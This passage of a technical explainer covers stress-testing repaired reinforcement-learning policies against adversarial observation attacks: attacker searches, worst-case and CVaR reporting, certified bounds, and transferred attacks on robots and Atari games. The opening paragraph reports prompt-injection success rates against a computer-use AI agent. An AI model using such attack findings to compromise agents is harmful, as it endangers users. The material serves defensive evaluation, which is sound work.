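Developers limit where the attacker may write, how long the text may be and how many attempts it gets. The number of attempts can matter a lot. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks worked on a single attempt and 78.6% had worked by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was still 57.1%. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance, about eight would have been enough to reach 78.6%. Some scenarios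 were probably much easier to attack than others, so an average over single attempts is a poor guide to the hardest or easiest of them.

Even many failed attacks show only that an agent resisted the kinds of attack people tried. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, thinks training has made it much harder. But after a test in which 6,000 attempts failed, he advised against using an agent where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

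## Checking that the repair worked

A test can reveal an attack that still works, but no test can try every attack. The result depends on how hard the defender searches, and a weak search makes any repair look good. The following procedure makes the search harder at each stage:

1. Measure the nominal return of both the original policy and the repaired one.
2. Freeze the repaired policy and train new attackers against it from scratch, using several kinds of attack.
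3. Train each kind of attacker many times with different settings.
4. Repeat the test with attacks that are stronger, weaker and differently timed than those used in training.
5. Report the worst results as well as the average.

Reinforcement learning can produce very different policies from the same settings, so reporting the median policy, as Zhang and colleagues (2021) did, is a fair way to compare methods. But a defender who plans to use one policy has to test that policy, because its robustness may be far from the median.

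### Why thirty attackers are too few

A learned attacker has its own settings, such as the learning rates of its policy and critic. If they are poorly chosen, the attacker learns badly and the policy it attacks looks robust. Andam and colleagues measured this problem in their September 2026 study of Advis, the penalty that reweights ordinary episodes. They tested each of six defences against 2,328 learned attackers on each of three simulated robots, while earlier work typically used about 30 to 200 attackers.

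| Attack | Settings tried | Random seeds | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust SARSA | 144 | 3 | 432 |
| SA-RL | 200 | 3 | 600 |
| PA-AD | 432 | 3 | 1,296 |

The PA-AD settings that worked best against one defence rarely worked best against another. For each defence, the best settings were the 5% that lowered the return most, or about 22 of the 432. These lists had low Jaccard similarity, which is the number of settings that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, two lists of 22 that share 4 settings have a similarity of 4/40, or 0.1. A defender who tunes an attack on the original policy and reuses its settings on the repaired one will therefore probably overestimate how well the repair worked.

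Testing the six defences took about 8,292 CPU-hours per robot, or roughly 1,400 per defence and 36 minutes per attacker. These figures exclude the search for good training settings.

A smaller search can save time early on. Andam and colleagues used 20 randomly chosen attackers to discard weak policies before running the full set. In a separate test on PA-ATLA policies, they tried 7, 14, 28 or 56 random settings for Robust SARSA. None found a stronger attack than the full grid, but the larger searches came closer. A few dozen attackers may therefore be enough to reject a bad repair but too few to confirm that a repair worked.

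Andam and colleagues also used the full set of attackers to choose each method's final training settings, so their published scores may be slightly too high. A defender can avoid this by reserving some attackers for the final test.

### The re-test of ATLA

ATLA trains against SA-RL, and PA-ATLA trains against PA-AD. The table shows each method's return without an attack and under the most damaging attacker of each kind.

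| Training | Robot | No attack | Robust SARSA | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | HalfCheetah | 5,401 | 974 | 343 | 447 |
| ATLA | Hopper | 3,261 | 869 | 1,452 | 896 |
| ATLA | Walker2d | 6,132 | 222 | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA | HalfCheetah | 4,294 | 2,577 | 1,934 | 2,115 |
| PA-ATLA | Hopper | 3,106 | 615 | 772 | 856 |
| PA-ATLA | Walker2d | 5,781 | 1,624 | 4,701 | 3,737 |

In five of the six rows, the lowest return came from a kind of attack that the policy had not trained against. On Walker2d, the PA-ATLA policy's return stayed at or above 3,737 under all 1,296 PA-AD attackers, but Robust SARSA, an older attack, cut it to 1,624. Testing with more PA-AD attackers would not have revealed this weakness.

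Zhang and colleagues originally reported a worst return of 2,170 for ATLA without memory on HalfCheetah, while Andam and colleagues found 343 in the re-test. Zhang's team had used 30 Robust SARSA attackers and 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers for each policy. The larger set of attackers in the re-test probably explains part of the drop, but Andam and colleagues also trained new policies with rewritten code and a newer simulator, and trained the ATLA policies for 2 million steps instead of 5 million.

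The re-test also left out the memory and the SA-Reg penalty that Zhang and colleagues added to get their best results, so it doesn't show that the full method fails. Without an undefended policy for comparison, it also can't show how much ATLA helped. In the original experiments, an undefended HalfCheetah policy fell to −660, so 343 would be an improvement by that standard.

### Varying the strength and timing

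A policy may withstand attacks at its training budget but fail against slightly stronger ones. On Walker2d, where the training budget was 0.05, Andam and colleagues also ran the Robust SARSA attack at 0.075 and 0.1. The return of the Advis policy fell from 3,190 to 1,936 and then to 910. On Hopper, raising the attack budget from 0.075 to 0.1 cut its return from 1,613 to 1,116, barely above that of a policy trained with SA-Reg (1,079). A defender who doesn't know how strong real attacks will be needs results at higher budgets as much as the result at the training budget.

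The benchmark by Zhang, Tan and colleagues combines results at different attack strengths into one score, which is the area under the curve of return against attack strength, relative to the return without an attack. The score is convenient but can make a poor policy look good. A robot with a return of 1,000 at every strength gets a perfect score, while one whose return falls from 5,000 to 3,000 gets a lower score despite always having the higher return. Reports should therefore give the return without an attack beside the score.

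Attacks at different times require separate tests. The attackers in the Advis study could alter the observation at every step. In principle, such an attacker could learn to strike only at critical steps, but it may never do so in training. A more direct test is to run short attacks at different times. In a task of 1,000 steps, the defender can run a ten-step attack starting at step 0, then at step 10, and so on, which gives 100 starting times. With 50 episodes for each, the test takes 5,000 episodes. Plotting the lost return against the starting time shows when the policy is most vulnerable. The defender has to repeat the test after the repair, because a policy that has learned a different route may have different critical steps.

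The test should also include a false signal that stays the same throughout an episode, as a sensor fault might. Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, computed a change to one randomly chosen frame of an Atari game and added it to every frame of another episode. The paper's measure of damage, impact, is 0 if the score stays the same and 1 if it falls to what the agent would get by always choosing the worst action.

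In the game JamesBond, applying the same change to every frame had an impact of 0.61, while computing a new change for each frame had an impact of only 0.10. The new changes caused various wrong actions, but the constant one kept pushing the policy towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. The test used ordinary policies, but it also works on repaired ones.

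If the finished system also filters its input, it has to be tested against an attacker that takes the filter into account. Zhang, Tan and colleagues found that compression, smoothing and added noise recovered little of the lost performance when the attacker adapted to them.

### Reporting the worst results

Suppose an evaluator tests two policies against the same ten attacks. The first policy earns a return of 4,000 against nine of them and 0 against the tenth, while the second earns 3,000 against all ten. The first policy has the higher mean (3,600 to 3,000) and the higher median, but the second has the higher minimum (3,000 to 0). An attacker who can search for the best attack on the first policy will use the tenth, so the second policy is safer.

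Andam and colleagues ranked five policies by their returns against 432 PA-AD settings. The policy with the highest mean and median return failed catastrophically against some attackers, while a lower-ranked policy never did.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is a compromise between the mean and the minimum. It is the average return against the worst fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. If the returns against $N$ attackers are sorted from lowest to highest as $G_{(1)}, \dots, G_{(N)}$, and $k = \alpha N$ is a whole number, then

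$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} G_{(i)}$$

These are the values for the two policies:

| Fraction of attackers | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 0 | 3,000 |
| Worst 20% | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Worst 40% | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Worst 50% | 3,200 | 3,000 |
| All | 3,600 | 3,000 |

The ranking changes at 40%, so a report that gives results for only one value of $\alpha$ can hide a disagreement. On Walker2d in the Advis study, for example, Advis did better than SA-Reg when $\alpha$ was 2% or less, and SA-Reg did better above that.

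CVaR also depends on which attackers the defender includes. If we add ten useless attackers to the example and the first policy earns 4,000 against each, its CVaR at 20% rises from 2,000 to 3,000, although the policy hasn't changed and its minimum is still 0. The minimum is therefore more relevant against a determined attacker, while CVaR is more useful for comparing policies that faced the same attackers.

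The lowest average return across attackers tends to understate the policy's true worst-case return, because it is partly the result of bad luck. Suppose a policy's return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 500, and 2,328 attackers are all equally strong. If each attacker gets 50 episodes, the lowest average will typically be about 240 below the true value. With 1,000 episodes each, as in the Advis study, the error is about 54. Running the attacker with the lowest average again on new episodes removes this bias.

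Averaging over episodes can also hide rare failures. Andam and colleagues summarize the returns under each attack with the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. If an attack makes a robot fall in 20% of episodes, earning 0, and the robot earns 4,000 in the others, the interquartile mean is 4,000, while the ordinary mean is 3,200. The "worst-case" figures in that study therefore describe the strongest attacker's typical result, and a defender concerned about rare falls should also report how often they happen.

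### Certified lower bounds

Every attack gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. If one attack reduces a policy's return to 900, the true worst case is 900 or lower. A certificate gives a lower bound that covers every attack within a budget, including untried ones. If both bounds apply to the same policy and budget, the true worst case lies between them.

The 2026 method by Li and colleagues, which adds random noise to the observations, works as follows:

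1. Run the noisy policy without an attacker and record its returns.
2. Calculate how far an attack could change the probabilities of what the policy observes.
3. Find the lowest average return possible if the probabilities of whole episodes change by at most that much.
4. Subtract a margin for sampling error, so that the result holds with 99% confidence.

Noise helps in the second step because it makes true and false observations overlap. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the attack's total size over the episode is at most $\varepsilon$, the total variation $D$ between the two sets of probabilities satisfies

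$$D \le 2\Phi\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sigma}\right) - 1$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Li and colleagues use this limit in an optimization problem, but a simpler inequality shows the idea. If returns always lie between $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$, then

$$J_{\text{attack}} \ge J - D\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min})$$

Suppose returns range from 0 to 100 and the noisy policy averages 80 without an attack. If $\varepsilon$ equals $\sigma$, $D$ is at most 0.38 and the certified return is about 42. If $\varepsilon$ is twice $\sigma$, the certified return falls to about 12. At three times $\sigma$, the calculation gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing beyond the known minimum return of 0.

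These limits are loose because the third step allows any change in the probabilities of episodes, including changes that no false observation could cause. In effect, the attacker may turn the best episodes directly into the worst ones. The sampling margin, which with 1,000 episodes is about 5% of the range of the averaged quantity, lowers the result further.

The total budget is a bigger obstacle for the robots. A Hopper attacker may change each of 11 readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps. The combined size of these changes, measured as the square root of the sum of their squares, is

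$$0.075 \times \sqrt{11 \times 1{,}000} \approx 7.9$$

Keeping $D$ at 0.38 would require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9, about 100 times the largest change the attacker can make to any one reading. The robot could hardly walk with that much noise. Less noise would improve its nominal return but leave almost nothing certified.

The certificate weakens quickly as the budget grows, even in small tasks. In the game Lunar Lander, Li and colleagues used noise of 0.05 and budgets up to 1. By their formula, $D$ can exceed 0.99 once the budget reaches about 0.26. Above that, the certificate guarantees little more than the lowest return the noisy policy can earn.

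Their method also certifies a measure that penalizes variation between episodes:

$$U_\beta(G) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta G}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[G] + \frac{\beta}{2}\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

Here $G$ is the return of an episode, and a more negative $\beta$ penalizes variation more strongly. The approximation holds when $\beta$ is close to zero. Suppose one policy earns 4,000 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest, while another always earns 3,000. If returns are measured in thousands, the first policy is worth 3.17 when $\beta$ is −0.4 and 2.84 when it is −0.6. The second is worth 3 in both cases, so the first is preferred at −0.4 and the second at −0.6.

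Li and colleagues found that training with some risk aversion generally raised the certified return, especially for large budgets. In Lunar Lander, the certified return improved as $\beta$ was lowered from −0.3 to −0.7, but fell at −0.8. A simulation of a machine that wears out suggests why. A cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading is less likely to change its decision, but a policy that is too cautious wastes money on repairs.

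The experiments covered only Lunar Lander, CartPole and the machine task. They compared certificates for different policies but didn't compare any certificate with the return under an actual attack, so the gap between the two in practice is unknown. For now, certificates are most useful in small tasks with a tight limit on the total change. For walking robots, most of the evidence comes from testing against attackers.

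### New sensitivity to other image changes

A repair can also make a policy worse at handling inputs it was not trained on. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, compared ordinary Atari policies with policies trained using SA-Reg or RADIAL. The test altered every frame in a fixed way that required no knowledge of the policy, such as rotating it by a few degrees or moving it by a pixel or two. The table gives the average impact over ten runs, where 1 means a complete collapse of the score.

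| Change | BankHeist: ordinary | SA-Reg | RADIAL | Pong: ordinary | SA-Reg | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tilted perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
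| Shift | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every change ruins every policy, so these results can't show which kind of training is better. The clearest difference favours SA-Reg, which almost eliminated the effect of blur in BankHeist. Korkmaz had chosen the strengths of the changes for tests on ordinary policies, which explains why those policies do so badly here.

The evidence that adversarial training made policies less robust comes from a second test, which varied the strength of the compression artefacts, brightness, rotation and contrast. Adding between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel's brightness made the adversarially trained policy's performance collapse almost totally but barely affected the ordinary one. The results support the conclusion that adversarial training made policies more sensitive to some natural changes at some strengths, and less sensitive to at least one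 other. This is narrower than Korkmaz's conclusion that ordinary training produces more robust policies.

The defences were never meant to cover brightness changes, which exceed their budget of 1/255. The brightness result still matters, because lighting changes even when no one is attacking the policy. Both defences are robustness penalties, so the study doesn't show whether alternating training has the same side effect.

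Korkmaz's explanation involves spatial frequency, or how quickly brightness varies across an image. Fine speckle has a high frequency, and a gradual change in lighting has a low one. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) searched for the smallest image change that would alter a policy's action in three Atari games. The changes found for policies trained with SA-Reg were more concentrated at low frequencies than those found for ordinary policies. The penalty may therefore make a policy less sensitive to speckle but more sensitive to smoother changes.

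The same study found input changes within the budget of 1/255 that altered the actions of policies trained with SA-Reg. A valid certificate for a state would rule out such changes in that state, so training presumably hadn't fully protected the states where they were found. A changed action doesn't necessarily lower the return.

In a second test in the 2021 study, Korkmaz set one pixel at a time to zero and measured how much the estimated value of the policy's chosen action dropped. To summarize how widely the sensitivity was spread across pixels, Korkmaz divided the sum of the drops by the square root of the sum of their squares. If $k$ pixels cause equal drops and the rest cause none, the result is $\sqrt{k}$.

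In Pong, the figure was 49.8 for the ordinary policy, equivalent to about 2,480 equally important pixels, and 1.95 for the adversarially trained one, equivalent to about 4. In BankHeist, the equivalent number of pixels fell from about 1,475 to 24. This suggests that the repaired policy may rely heavily on a few pixels, so a defender should test small patches as well as slight changes to the whole image.

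### Old attacks that still work

An attacker may not need to study the repaired policy. In the 2022 study, Korkmaz computed image changes using ordinary policies and applied them to policies trained with SA-Reg. Each change came from one random frame, either of the same game or of a different one, and stayed the same throughout the new episode. Korkmaz compared these changes with random noise of the same overall size.

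| Game | Random noise | Change from the same game | Change from another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Pong | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| BankHeist | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The noise did little harm, so the damage depended on the pattern, not just its size. In RoadRunner, a pattern computed on the game CrazyClimber did more harm than one computed on RoadRunner itself. Korkmaz attributes this to image features that policies learn in several games and that adversarial training doesn't remove.

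The test covers three games with ten episodes each. It also limits the overall size of each change instead of the change to each pixel, so some pixels may have changed more than the training budget allowed. The results therefore don't contradict the penalty's success against attacks within that budget, but they give a defender a reason to keep a collection of old attacks and try them on every repaired policy. This takes much less computation than training new attackers.

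### Performance without an attack

Training against attacks can lower the nominal return, but it doesn't always. The results of Zhang and colleagues (2021) on four robots include examples of both:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no memory | 3,167 | 4,472 | 5,687 | 7,117 |
| SA-Reg, no memory | 3,705 | 4,487 | 4,292 | 3,632 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 | 3,138 | 4,894 | 5,417 |
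| Ordinary, with memory | 3,060 | 2,785 | 5,696 | 5,609 |
| ATLA, with memory | 3,487 | 3,920 | 5,612 | 5,766 |
| ATLA, with memory and SA-Reg | 3,291 | 3,842 | 5,359 | 6,157 |

ATLA lowered the nominal return on all four robots without memory, but raised it on three with memory. ATLA trained for longer on those three, which may explain some of the gain. On Ant, where both methods trained for equally long, the return fell slightly.

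The SA-Reg result on Hopper doesn't have this problem, because both policies trained for the same number of steps. The average reward rose from 3,167 to 3,705, and the standard deviation between episodes fell from 542 to 2. The ordinary policy probably stumbled sometimes without an attacker, and a network that reacts less to small changes may have moved more steadily. Chung and Zhang's voltage-control policies also did slightly better without an attack after adversarial training.

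When the nominal return does fall, whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen, as it did for the retrained StarCraft II team. On HalfCheetah, the ordinary policy without memory earned 7,117 normally and −660 under the strongest attack, while SA-Reg earned 3,632 and 3,028. If a fraction $q$ of episodes contain the strongest attack, SA-Reg earns more on average when

$$3{,}028q + 3{,}632(1-q) > -660q + 7{,}117(1-q)$$

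which requires $q$ to be above 49%. ATLA with memory and SA-Reg earned 6,157 normally and 4,806 under attack, which lowers the threshold to 15%. A defender who cares more about avoiding a disaster than about the average return may accept either repair at a much lower rate of attack.
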